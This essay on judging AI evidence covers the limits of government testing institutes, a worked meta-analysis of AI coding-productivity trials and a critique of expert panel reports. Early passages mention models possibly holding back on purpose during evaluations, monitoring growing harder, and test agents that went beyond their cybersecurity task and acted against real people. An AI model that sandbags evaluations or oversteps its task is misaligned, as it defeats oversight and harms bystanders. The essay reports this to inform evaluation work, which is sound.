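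Evaluation awareness mainly weakens results that would justify less caution. If a model does something harmful in a test, that shows it can happen, whatever the model believed about the situation. Awareness doesn't weaken the Zero Energy successes either, because knowing about a test does not help a model break into a hardened network. But it could explain a failure, if the model held back on purpose, or a spotless safety record. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, which provides evidence from outside formal tests, but such monitoring may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of models before release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening.

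### The limits of the institutes

An institute testing a closed model depends on the company it is checking. Only the developer can provide an unreleased version or one without safeguards, and it can decide how long the institute has for testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. GPT-6 Astra's median run took nearly two days, so a short testing period limits how many long runs the testers can fit in and how thoroughly they can look for better prompts. Institutes don't need permission to test open models, and CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented chips. It is therefore easier to examine foreign open models thoroughly than domestic closed ones, even if the closed ones are more capable.

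The samples are small, both in runs and in tasks. A dozen runs are enough to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that never does. But all of them took place on one simulated network, so more runs would not show how the models would do on another. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so they do not show that OpenAI is ahead of its rivals in this field.

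Institutes also have to run tests of dangerous capabilities safely. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and taken action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and by October had resumed most of its work, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The agents had been given internet access because real attackers have it. Restricting that access was plainly justified, but it makes the tests less like real attacks.

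Government institutes can be independent of AI companies and still face political pressure. AISI belongs to a government department. In the United States, the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and CAISI's role includes helping to secure American leadership in AI. Even if every evaluation is sound, the collection could mislead if tests or results are selected to support a political aim. The best evidence against this concern is that CAISI has published a finding favorable to a Chinese model, reporting that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

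Outsiders can check some of this work. DeepSeek V4 and several of the benchmarks are public, and CAISI ran its agents with Inspect, a publicly available toolkit. AISI has also begun to release parts of its other evaluation software. With enough computing power, a university could repeat the science and mathematics tests. It could not repeat PortBench, which CAISI keeps private and had not described in detail when it published the scores, or Zero Energy, which would require access to AISI's network and to models without safeguards.

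Some of this secrecy is useful, since publishing the tasks would soon contaminate them and publishing working attacks would be reckless. Institutes can still publish the number of runs, the budget, the model version and every known fault, as AISI largely did. They should also separate their own results from the developer's. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 draws on both, and a reader who mistook a company's own score for a government finding would give it too much weight. An institute in another country could rerun the parts that must stay secret under the same restrictions and publish whether it got the same result.

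## Pooling studies statistically

In a systematic review, researchers collect and judge every relevant study of a question by rules set in advance. A meta-analysis then averages the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Software development suits both methods because it is one of the few kinds of skilled work in which researchers have run several randomised trials of AI assistance.

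### The steps of a systematic review

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. They began with a narrow question, whether AI assistance changes how quickly programmers work or how much code they produce, and publicly registered their plan in advance. Their search of four databases returned 10,115 records, from which they kept only studies that compared programming with and without AI and measured the outcome objectively. After a further search through citations, 23 studies qualified, 14 on productivity and 9 on learning.

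Next, two people independently rated each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design or conduct pushed the result in one direction. They then resolved their disagreements. But only one person decided which studies qualified, so a mistake there could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Why counting studies misleads

The simplest way to combine studies is to count the results for and against. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted results because studies of AI coding assistants measured productivity in too many ways for a meta-analysis. Of 167 results, 63.5% favoured AI and 10.2% went against it. The favourable share was 81.5% where researchers had only described a tendency, but 53.9% where they had run a statistical test. The overall share therefore depends on how many results of each kind the literature contains.

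Even counting only the results of statistical tests can give the wrong answer. Suppose AI does save time, but each trial is so small that it has only a 40% chance of detecting the saving. About six trials in ten will find no significant effect, and a reader who counts them will conclude that AI doesn't help. Adding more trials of the same size would make it more likely that most of them miss the effect.

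### The randomised trials

The table gives the main trials. A minus sign means people took less time with AI. The last three rows show the amount of work completed instead, so a plus sign there means people completed more with AI.

| Trial | Participants | Tools | Outcome | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Time to write a simple web server | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
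| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Three Google coding features, 2024 | Time on a set task | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Time on tasks in their own projects | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| METR follow-up, returning | 10 of the same 16 | Tools of late 2025 | As above | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
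| METR follow-up, new | 47 open-source developers | Tools of late 2025 | As above | −4% (−15% to +9%) |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | 1,746 developers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Pull requests per week | +27% (+2% to +53%) |
| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | 320 developers | GitHub Copilot, 2023 | Pull requests per week | +18% (−19% to +55%) |
| Cui and colleagues, unnamed company | 3,054 developers | GitHub Copilot, 2023 | Pull requests per week | +54% (−30% to +138%) |

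*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest time saving. The study paid freelancers more for finishing sooner and compared only those who finished (35 of 45 with Copilot and 35 of 50 without). Paradis and colleagues found that developers at Google took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. That difference was statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for the developers' seniority and habits, but not after.

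In the study by Becker and colleagues, tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder. The researchers adjusted for the difficulty that developers had predicted in advance, which reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. In its follow-up, METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, and 30% to 50% of them said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the follow-up likely understates the time saved.

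*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials that three companies had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. It counted pull requests, the packages of finished changes that a developer submits for review.

Of the five time estimates, one shows a statistically significant speed-up, one shows a significant slowdown, and three show no statistically significant difference, so counting significant results would give a tie. But four of the five estimates lean towards time saved.

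### Putting the results on one scale

Percentages are awkward to average because halving a time (−50%) and doubling it (+100%) are equal and opposite changes but do not average to zero. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of times fixes this, since ln 0.5 is −0.69 and ln 2 is +0.69. A 19% slowdown becomes ln 1.19, or +0.174. Its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is the width of the 95% interval on the same scale divided by 3.92: (ln 1.39 − ln 1.02)/3.92 = 0.079. Peng and colleagues give an interval that is symmetrical in percentage points but not in logarithms, so the standard error for their study is only approximate.

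This conversion is valid for the five estimates of time but not for pull requests. If developers worked the same total hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, completing 26% more pull requests would mean spending 21% less time on each (1/1.26 = 0.79). But AI may lead developers to split their work into smaller pull requests or to spend more of the week coding. The figures from Cui and colleagues also describe developers who took up the tool because their company offered it, whereas the METR trials include every task on which AI was allowed, even if the developer didn't use it.

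A reviewer also cannot convert people's impressions into measured time. The freelancers estimated that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, less than the trial measured, while the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no fixed correction would fix both. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they had those earlier errors in mind.

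*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports that developers using AI finished a first task in 30.7% less time, but this figure compares medians and lacks the standard error needed for pooling. When other developers later had to change the resulting code, their times did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it.

### A meta-analysis worked through

The simplest way to pool trials is to assume that they all estimate the same true effect and weight each one by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. Cui and colleagues combined the results from their three companies this way. Microsoft gets 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the unnamed company 6%. The pooled estimate is a 26% increase in pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points.

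That assumption is hard to defend for the five time estimates, which differ in people, tasks and tools. A random-effects model allows each trial *i* to have its own true effect. These true effects vary around an average, μ, with a variance called τ² (tau squared). If *y* is a trial's result and *s* its standard error, then:

weight *w*ᵢ = 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²), and μ = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

| Estimate | *y* | *s* | Share of weight |
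|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | −0.816 | 0.392 | 5% |
| Paradis and colleagues | −0.240 | 0.138 | 20% |
| Becker and colleagues | +0.174 | 0.079 | 27% |
| METR, returning developers | −0.198 | 0.144 | 19% |
| METR, new developers | −0.041 | 0.063 | 29% |

Finding τ² takes two steps. The first is to measure how far the results scatter around their simple weighted average, which here is −0.019. The statistic *Q* adds up the squared distances, each divided by *s*², and comes to 14.3. If all five trials had the same true effect, *Q* would be about 4, one less than the number of estimates. The share of the scatter beyond chance is called *I*²:

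*I*² = (14.3 − 4)/14.3 = 72%

The second step turns the excess into a variance, τ². The common DerSimonian–Laird method divides the excess by Σ*v*ᵢ − Σ*v*ᵢ²/Σ*v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ². Here the divisor is 516 − 179 = 337, so τ² = 10.3/337 = 0.031.

The weights now sum to 100.9 and the weighted results to −9.58, so μ = −9.58/100.9 = −0.095. Its standard error is 1/√100.9, or 0.100. In percentage terms, developers took 9% less time with AI on average, with a 95% interval from 25% less to 11% more. A stricter method designed for small numbers of trials (Hartung–Knapp) widens the interval to between 34% less and 26% more.

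That interval concerns the average. An official who wants to know what might happen in a new setting needs the prediction interval, which also includes the variation between settings:

μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²) = −0.095 ± 3.18 × √(0.031 + 0.010)

With only five estimates, *t* is 3.18, and the interval runs from 52% less time to 73% more. It is this wide partly because five estimates give little information about how much the effect varies between settings. Even so, promising any particular company a 9% saving would be a mistake.

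The average also depends on which estimates are included. Ten developers took part in both METR trials, so two of the five estimates aren't independent. Excluding the returning developers changes the average saving to 7%. Excluding the whole follow-up, which METR considers unreliable, changes it to 16%, with an interval from 45% less time to 30% more.

Copying a figure wrongly can matter just as much. METR's estimate for its original developers went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less in the follow-up. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged", so the reviewers seem to have missed the minus sign. Entering the 18% as a slowdown would shrink the pooled time saving from 9% to less than 2%.

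### What the average describes

No trial in the table used a representative sample of the world's programmers. The trials are weighted by statistical precision, which gives about three quarters of the total weight to METR's open-source developers, a small part of the profession. The 9% average therefore mostly reflects people working on their own open-source projects, along with some Google engineers and freelancers. A firm that builds small websites from scratch would learn more from the trial closest to its own work than from the average.

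Maier and colleagues pooled 16 productivity estimates, some from non-randomised studies. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. They describe such intervals as the expected range of true effects, but that range is the prediction interval, which they don't report. Calculated from their estimate of the variance between studies (τ² = 0.22), it runs from about −0.71 to 1.37. If true effects follow a bell curve, AI would lower productivity in roughly a quarter of settings. It is therefore fair to read their data as showing both that AI raises productivity on average and that it often lowers it.

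### Testing the explanations

Reviewers usually look for features of the trials that explain why the results differ. With only five estimates, any of a dozen features could match the differences by chance, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies for each feature examined. Comparisons within a single trial are usually more trustworthy, because everything else about the trial stays the same.

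Experience is the most popular explanation. In the freelancers' trial, Copilot saved about eight fewer minutes for each extra year of experience, though this could be due to chance. Cui and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced developers. At Google, however, the estimated benefit was slightly larger for senior engineers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wittig and colleagues found that juniors mostly gain across the wider literature, while the results for seniors conflict. Experience probably matters in some settings, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

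Familiarity with the code is a somewhat better supported explanation. Google's engineers had never seen the code they had to edit, while the developers in METR's first group had worked on their projects for five years on average. AI also slowed METR's developers more on the tasks they knew best. This comparison within the trial is useful, but Becker and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to test many such explanations reliably.

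METR's own pair of trials is the best test of the effect of model date, because ten developers took part in both. The estimate moved from +0.174 to −0.198, a difference of 0.372 with a standard error of about 0.164. If the two estimates were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The known selection effects also probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. Newer tools are therefore a likely explanation, though the pay also changed, and the six developers who didn't return may differ from the ten who did.

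Maier and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They added studies to their average in order of publication, found that it settled at about 0.33, and suggested that more capable models may not be the main source of productivity gains. Their evidence can't support this, because a running average barely changes when one new study is added to fifteen old ones, and at least nine of the 16 estimates involve GPT-3.5 or older models. Publication order is also a poor guide to the age of the tools, since the 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues covers trials that began in 2022.

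### Rating certainty with GRADE

GRADE, medicine's system for rating evidence, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies differ from the question in people, treatment or outcome), imprecision and signs of unpublished results. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.

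One example is the finding that AI assistants available in December 2026 help professional developers finish their tasks faster. The five time estimates would fare roughly as follows.

| Consideration | Judgement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Design | All five estimates come from randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | One trial counts only finishers; developers withheld tasks from another | Moderate |
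| Inconsistency | *I*² is 72%, with significant results in both directions | Low |
| Indirectness | The newest tools are a year old | Very low |

The pooled interval also includes the possibility of no effect, which would normally count as imprecision. But the interval is wide largely because the results are inconsistent, so rating the evidence down for both would count the same problem twice. METR's selection effects probably hid a benefit, which could be a reason to rate up the evidence from an observational study. That wouldn't help here, because neither of METR's two new estimates clearly shows a benefit.

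A certainty rating applies to a specific finding, so a narrower finding can have a higher rating. "In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers on mature projects they knew well" rests on a single trial, but that trial tested exactly this claim. Reviewers might lower the rating one level, to moderate, for imprecision, because the trial had only 16 developers and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. A very low rating means that the true effect could easily be very different from the estimate, not that AI is useless to developers.

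### Merging benchmarks into one index

Benchmark scores raise a similar problem, because 60% on an easy test may be less impressive than 30% on a hard one, and few models have taken every test. Item response theory, the method from educational testing behind CAISI's combined score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, can deal with both. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

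*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, like θ and δ in CAISI's formula. The extra term, *a*, is how sharply scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose two benchmarks both have *a* = 1, and the difficulty of the first is set to 0. A model scores 73% on the first and 12% on the second.

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 73% | 12% | 1 |
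| X | 88% | not taken | 2 |
| Y | not taken | 50% | 3 |

The linking model's score of 73% on the first benchmark means its ability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 12% on the second means its ability is 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty. With the first benchmark's difficulty set at 0, the second's is therefore 3. Model X's 88% on the first benchmark gives it an ability of 2, and model Y's 50% on the second gives it an ability of 3, so Y is more capable despite its lower score. The formula also predicts that X would score about 27% on the second benchmark, which testers can check.

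Such an index is good for following general progress over many years, since new benchmarks can replace those that models have mastered. But like CAISI's combined score, it treats capability as one quantity and can hide a model's weakness in a particular field. The choice of benchmarks also weights the index implicitly, so adding several mathematics tests makes mathematics count for more. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. The index can't measure a skill that the benchmarks leave out, however many scores it combines.

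### Separating models, tasks and prompts

A random-effects meta-analysis is the simplest kind of hierarchical model, with results grouped by trial. The same method can split the variation in AI test scores into the parts due to the model, the task, the prompt and luck. In a simple version:

score = average + model effect + task effect + prompt effect + remainder

Estimating each part shows testers where to spend their effort. Suppose a model's success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, changing the prompt's wording shifts all its scores with a standard deviation of 6, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 20. With 100 tasks and one prompt, the standard error of the model's average score is:

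√(30²/100 + 6²/1 + 20²/100) = √(9 + 36 + 4) = 7 points

Testing 1,000 tasks with the same prompt reduces the standard error only to about 6.1 points. Testing the original 100 tasks with ten prompts each takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 3.6. A laboratory that used a single prompt and reported only the variation between tasks would give a standard error of about 3.6 points, half the true one. Two laboratories using different prompts could then seem to contradict each other even though neither had made a mistake.

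METR's first trial has the same structure, with 246 tasks done by only 16 developers. More tasks from the same developers would have provided more information about them, but little about anyone else.

### When pooling is wrong

Pooling is wrong when the studies measure different things. Maier and colleagues combined task times, code contributions and lines of code by dividing each difference by the spread among participants. This gives every study the same unit, but the size of that unit depends on how much the participants varied. At Google, 0.33 standard deviations corresponds to about 20% less time, but in a group whose times varied half as much, it would correspond to about 11%. The conversion also can't make lines of code a measure of useful work, which is a problem of construct validity. Wittig and colleagues were right that the whole literature they reviewed couldn't be pooled, but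 that doesn't rule out pooling a few trials that all measured time.

Pooling also can't remove a flaw that the studies share. If five trials all overstate the benefit by ten points, so will their average, and its narrower interval will make the wrong figure look more certain. In the data that Maier and colleagues used, laboratory studies showed a large effect (0.73) and open-source studies almost none (0.01). They attribute the gap to the simpler tasks in laboratories. But they rated all seven laboratory studies at high risk of bias, so their data can't separate the effect of simple tasks from that of weak methods. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and they concluded that their findings hold regardless of study quality. With only 16 estimates, it is much safer to conclude that whether study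 quality matters is unknown. Commercial interest may be another shared bias, because employees of Microsoft, GitHub or Google helped to run or analyse every trial in the table except METR's.

Unpublished results can distort an average too. Most abandoned trials are never published, but Cui and colleagues report a fourth trial, at Accenture, which the company abandoned after a large layoff. It suggested that developers completed 39% fewer pull requests with AI, with a very large margin of error. Including it lowers their average increase from 26% to 21%. They had good reason to leave it out, since the data on who used the tool were missing.

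Reviewers look for missing results by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies that found little effect went unpublished. Maier and colleagues found a strong pattern of this kind. They also estimated how many studies were missing and got zero, so they suggest that real differences between settings caused the pattern. They may be right, but the method behind that estimate works poorly when results vary this much, so the estimate is weak evidence that no studies are missing.

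The opposite mistake is to count one study twice. The three company trials appear in both the working paper by Cui and colleagues and a journal article, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. A reviewer who included both would give the same developers double weight.

### Living reviews

An ordinary review leaves out studies published after its search ends. Maier and colleagues stopped searching on 5 December 2025 and released their results in May 2026, so they missed METR's follow-up from February. A living review stays current by repeating the search on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, and adding any new studies. Medical researchers used living reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic, when new trials of treatments came out every week.

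A living review of AI would need to separate recent results from older ones, which most medical living reviews don't have to do. A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, so reviewers can keep averaging old and new trials together. Old trials of AI tools describe products that people have stopped using, and as these trials accumulated in the average, they would hide any recent change. The reviewers could record the model and test date for every estimate, publish a separate average for tools from the past year, and keep the older results to show the trend. They should also decide in advance how much new evidence it takes to change the conclusion, because an average recalculated every month will eventually reach statistical significance by chance.

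Maier and colleagues have published their data and code, so another team could easily keep their review updated as new trials appear. Finding enough new trials to add would be harder, because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

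## Reports by expert panels

A meta-analysis needs several studies that measured the same thing. For many of the questions ministers ask, such as whether AI is destroying jobs, the evidence is a mixture of trials, surveys, benchmarks and theory, which cannot be averaged. Governments therefore ask panels of experts to read the evidence and report what it shows. How much to trust their report depends on who writes it, who can object, and whether readers can see where the experts disagreed.

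### How the two main reports are made

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The company reviewers came from 18 firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewers could comment but had no veto. The writers jointly decided on the content, and Bengio had final responsibility for it. The report came out in February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025.

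The writers do not limit themselves to peer-reviewed research. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the first edition's writers chose their sources. Bommasani, who later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, reports that they judged whether a source was original, whether it had made an impact, and whether it was open about its methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This approach suits a field in which peer review can take longer than a model stays on the market and companies' own documents are often the only source. But it relies more on the writers' judgement than a systematic review does. Maier and colleagues, for example, registered their plan and counted the records they searched, so a reader can check whether they left out a study that met their criteria.

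The United Nations panel worked much faster. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, they first met in March, and their report came out on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said at the launch briefing that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They had full discretion over the content and planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication. Like the Safety Report, their report cites preprints and company web pages as well as journal articles.

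The 40 members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably they meant "unanimous"), and none of them has to endorse every point. Ressa, however, called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions can't both be exact, since the disclaimer would be unnecessary if every member agreed with everything. If some members rejected particular findings, it would help readers to know which ones.

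The Safety Report and the UN panel's report share contributors, so a claim that appears in both does not have two independent confirmations. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the Safety Report and sit on the UN panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report, for example when it writes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

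### How climate scientists express doubt

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, has a stricter way of expressing uncertainty. It grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately grades the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both grades to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. When it can estimate a probability, it uses terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

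Grading the amount of evidence separately from the level of agreement helps governments tell whether a question has too little research or conflicting results. If a question has only three small studies and they all agree, governments can pay for more research of the same kind. If it has 30 large studies that disagree, more of the same will probably not help, and someone needs to find out why the results differ. The table shows how a panel might grade some claims about AI, though another panel could reasonably choose different grades.

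| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models' scores on science exam questions rose sharply from 2023 to 2026 | Robust | High |
| AI assistants help professional developers finish tasks faster | Medium | Low |
| Some models can detect changes to their own activations | Limited | Medium |
| AI will greatly speed up AI research by 2030 | Limited | Low |

Neither AI report has an equivalent system. Bengio and colleagues describe outcomes as "likely" or "plausible" without attaching probabilities to the words, so one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. They do identify gaps in the evidence and use other organisations' forecasts and scenarios to show a range of futures. The UN panel lists areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These lists are useful, but officials can't use them to judge how much confidence to place in the reports' other findings.

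Claims in this field can be stated precisely. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is 95–100% confident that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027.

### What "inconclusive" hides

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on how AI augments people's abilities "inconclusive". They cite several studies that found gains and METR's trial, which found a slowdown. They also explain that the benefit depends on the task and the user's skill, and that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person and the model will do together. That is a useful conclusion in itself, so it would be more accurate to write that AI assistance helps in many settings and hinders in some, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

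A few pages earlier in the same chapter, a heading states that AI is increasing productivity in medicine, education, software development and other sectors. The text below it supports this for software and for work such as customer service, but for medicine it describes diagnostic accuracy in simulated settings, and for education it describes how quickly schools have adopted AI. An enthusiast and a sceptic could cite the same report, one quoting this heading and the other quoting "inconclusive". Grading each claim separately would probably have revealed the mismatch to the writers.

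### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The UN panel reports that relative employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel treats this difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

That may be true, but the two studies it cites also differ in design. The American figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records. The Danish one comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which links surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records.

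| | American study | Danish study | How the difference could create a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 22 to 25 | Workers of all ages | A fall among the young almost vanishes in the average |
| Comparison | More exposed occupations against less exposed ones | People and workplaces using chatbots against those not using them | A fall that affects users and non-users equally cancels out |
| Period | Into 2025 | Surveys in late 2023 and 2024 | The effect may have grown |

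Age alone could account for most of the gap. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in exposed occupations. If their employment falls by 15% and nobody else's changes, total employment in those occupations falls by only 1.2%. A study of all workers could easily report that drop as close to zero.

The decline is also relative, so much of it could come from growth in other occupations. If jobs for young people fell by 6% in exposed occupations and rose by 11% in others, the relative decline would be about 15%. Some of the American decline may also have causes other than AI, such as higher interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom in technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address this by comparing occupations within the same firm, since a general hiring freeze should affect all of them. This comparison would not rule out a cause that affected programmers more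 than other staff.

The institutional explanation is also incomplete without a specific institution. Denmark is a poor example of the obvious candidate, strict protection against dismissal, because Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily. The state supports those who lose their jobs with benefits and retraining. Retraining or collective bargaining may explain the difference, but the panel's comparison cannot show this because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

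A better test would apply both methods in both countries, with the same ages, occupations and dates. If the American method also found a decline of about 15% among young Danes, institutions would have no difference between the countries to explain. If the gap remained, researchers could add countries with similar economies but different labour laws. Until then, the panel could report both findings and say that differences between the studies might explain the gap.

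Elsewhere in the report, the panel writes more cautiously that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. Bengio and colleagues also handle the question better in the Safety Report. They find no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. That summary fits both job studies and doesn't offer an untested explanation.

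The panel also gives two accounts of why economists disagree about the future. At the launch, Bengio said that it was typically because they have different pictures of how capable AI will become. But a footnote in the report on a large survey of economists and other forecasters attributes most of the disagreement to different views of how labour markets will absorb AI. People in that survey still disagreed widely when they considered the same scenario for AI progress. The footnote's account has better support because it rests on an analysis of the forecasters' answers. If it is right, better forecasts of what models can do would not resolve most of the economic disagreement.

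### A consensus on mathematics that lasted three months

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI cannot perform, including solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning (combining many steps or ideas).

There were already reasons to expect this to change. In the autumn of 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. The Safety Report itself mentions that AI systems had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing ones designed by people, an achievement many people would call novel insight.

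In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, the UN panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88%, and its summary of AI's limitations did not mention mathematics. After the hundreds of results in October and the solution of the invariant subspace problem in December, the February statement was no longer a reasonable description of what AI can do in mathematics.

These results do not refute the sentence, because it describes what experts believed. Most experts may well have held that belief in February, shortly before it proved wrong. But an official reads such a sentence as a fact about AI. The list is also weak evidence of what experts thought, because it does not show how many agreed or how anyone found out.

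The claim also doesn't specify a model, date or success rate. It doesn't define "novel insight", so someone could defend it indefinitely by arguing that each newly solved problem didn't really need any. It also covers both mathematics and science. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical idea within hours, but an idea in biology may need years of experiments, so the mathematical results don't settle the scientific half of the claim.

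A more durable version might read, "In tests published before December 2025, leading models rarely solved mathematics problems that needed a new idea. This may change within a year." The first sentence would remain true, and officials who read the second would know to check again. Other items on the list also need checking, such as the claim that AI cannot independently carry out projects lasting several days, although METR's latest figures suggest that the best models can complete some software tasks that take a person a week.

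Panels should also state the conditions behind scores. The UN panel gives the best FrontierMath score in January 2025 as 19%, while Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give about 10% for the start of 2025. The figures may come from different models, settings or parts of the benchmark. A reader who took the starting score from one source and the latest score from the other would get the rate of progress wrong.

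### Updating between editions

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argue that a single annual report can't keep up with the field. The Safety Report's team has therefore published shorter Key Updates. One appeared in October 2025, nine months after the first edition, and covered advances in capabilities and what they meant for risks. It noted, for example, that reasoning models had gone from a recent development to a tool that millions of people used daily.

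Another report, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. This claim will remain useful because it states the number of attempts and the success rate, so later testers can repeat the measurement and show whether safeguards have improved.

Both updates came out before the February report, so they could not correct it. A two-sentence correction after the May result would have been enough. Updates would be especially useful if they marked which of the previous edition's main statements no longer hold.

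The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish annual reports and short briefs on particular subjects. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform intergovernmental talks in May 2027. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) describes the 2027 report as the panel's first comprehensive one.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) has published reports much less often, in 2016, 2021 and November 2026. Five years between reports is far too long to track what models can do, but the gap lets a panel compare what happened with what earlier panels expected. A notice published alongside Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarises the new report as finding that the technology "has outrun both expectations and governance".

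### Whether AI needs a way to form consensus

Bommasani argues that AI research has many ways to produce evidence and a few ways to synthesise it, but no established way to form a scientific consensus. By consensus he means general agreement among experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. The Safety Report can describe where experts already agree, but its role does not include bringing opponents together until they agree or can explain why they don't.

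The IPCC assesses conflicting findings through groups of scientists who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, not by voting. If they can't agree, they can describe the alternative interpretations, and Bommasani notes that their reports include attached comments recording dissent. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. Bengio said the UN's AI panel leaves policy to a separate body partly to avoid the political wrangling this editing has caused.

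Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, to take on the task. He suggests starting with a permanent working group, a category for papers that analyse conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The surveys would at least show what share of those researchers agree, in place of phrases such as "most experts agree".

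Bommasani argues that expert panels can work even though AI researchers are divided, because climate scientists were divided too and people who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to look for it. For example, experts disagree about how dangerous it is to release models for anyone to download, but many agree that they should measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do.

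This reply also suggests that a consensus process should concentrate on which tests are valid. Forming a consensus is slow, and the IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years. Agreement about what models cannot do may be out of date within months, whereas agreement about tests could last through several generations of models. For example, Bommasani would have researchers work out which evaluations are trustworthy and what regulators should measure when they decide which developers a rule covers.

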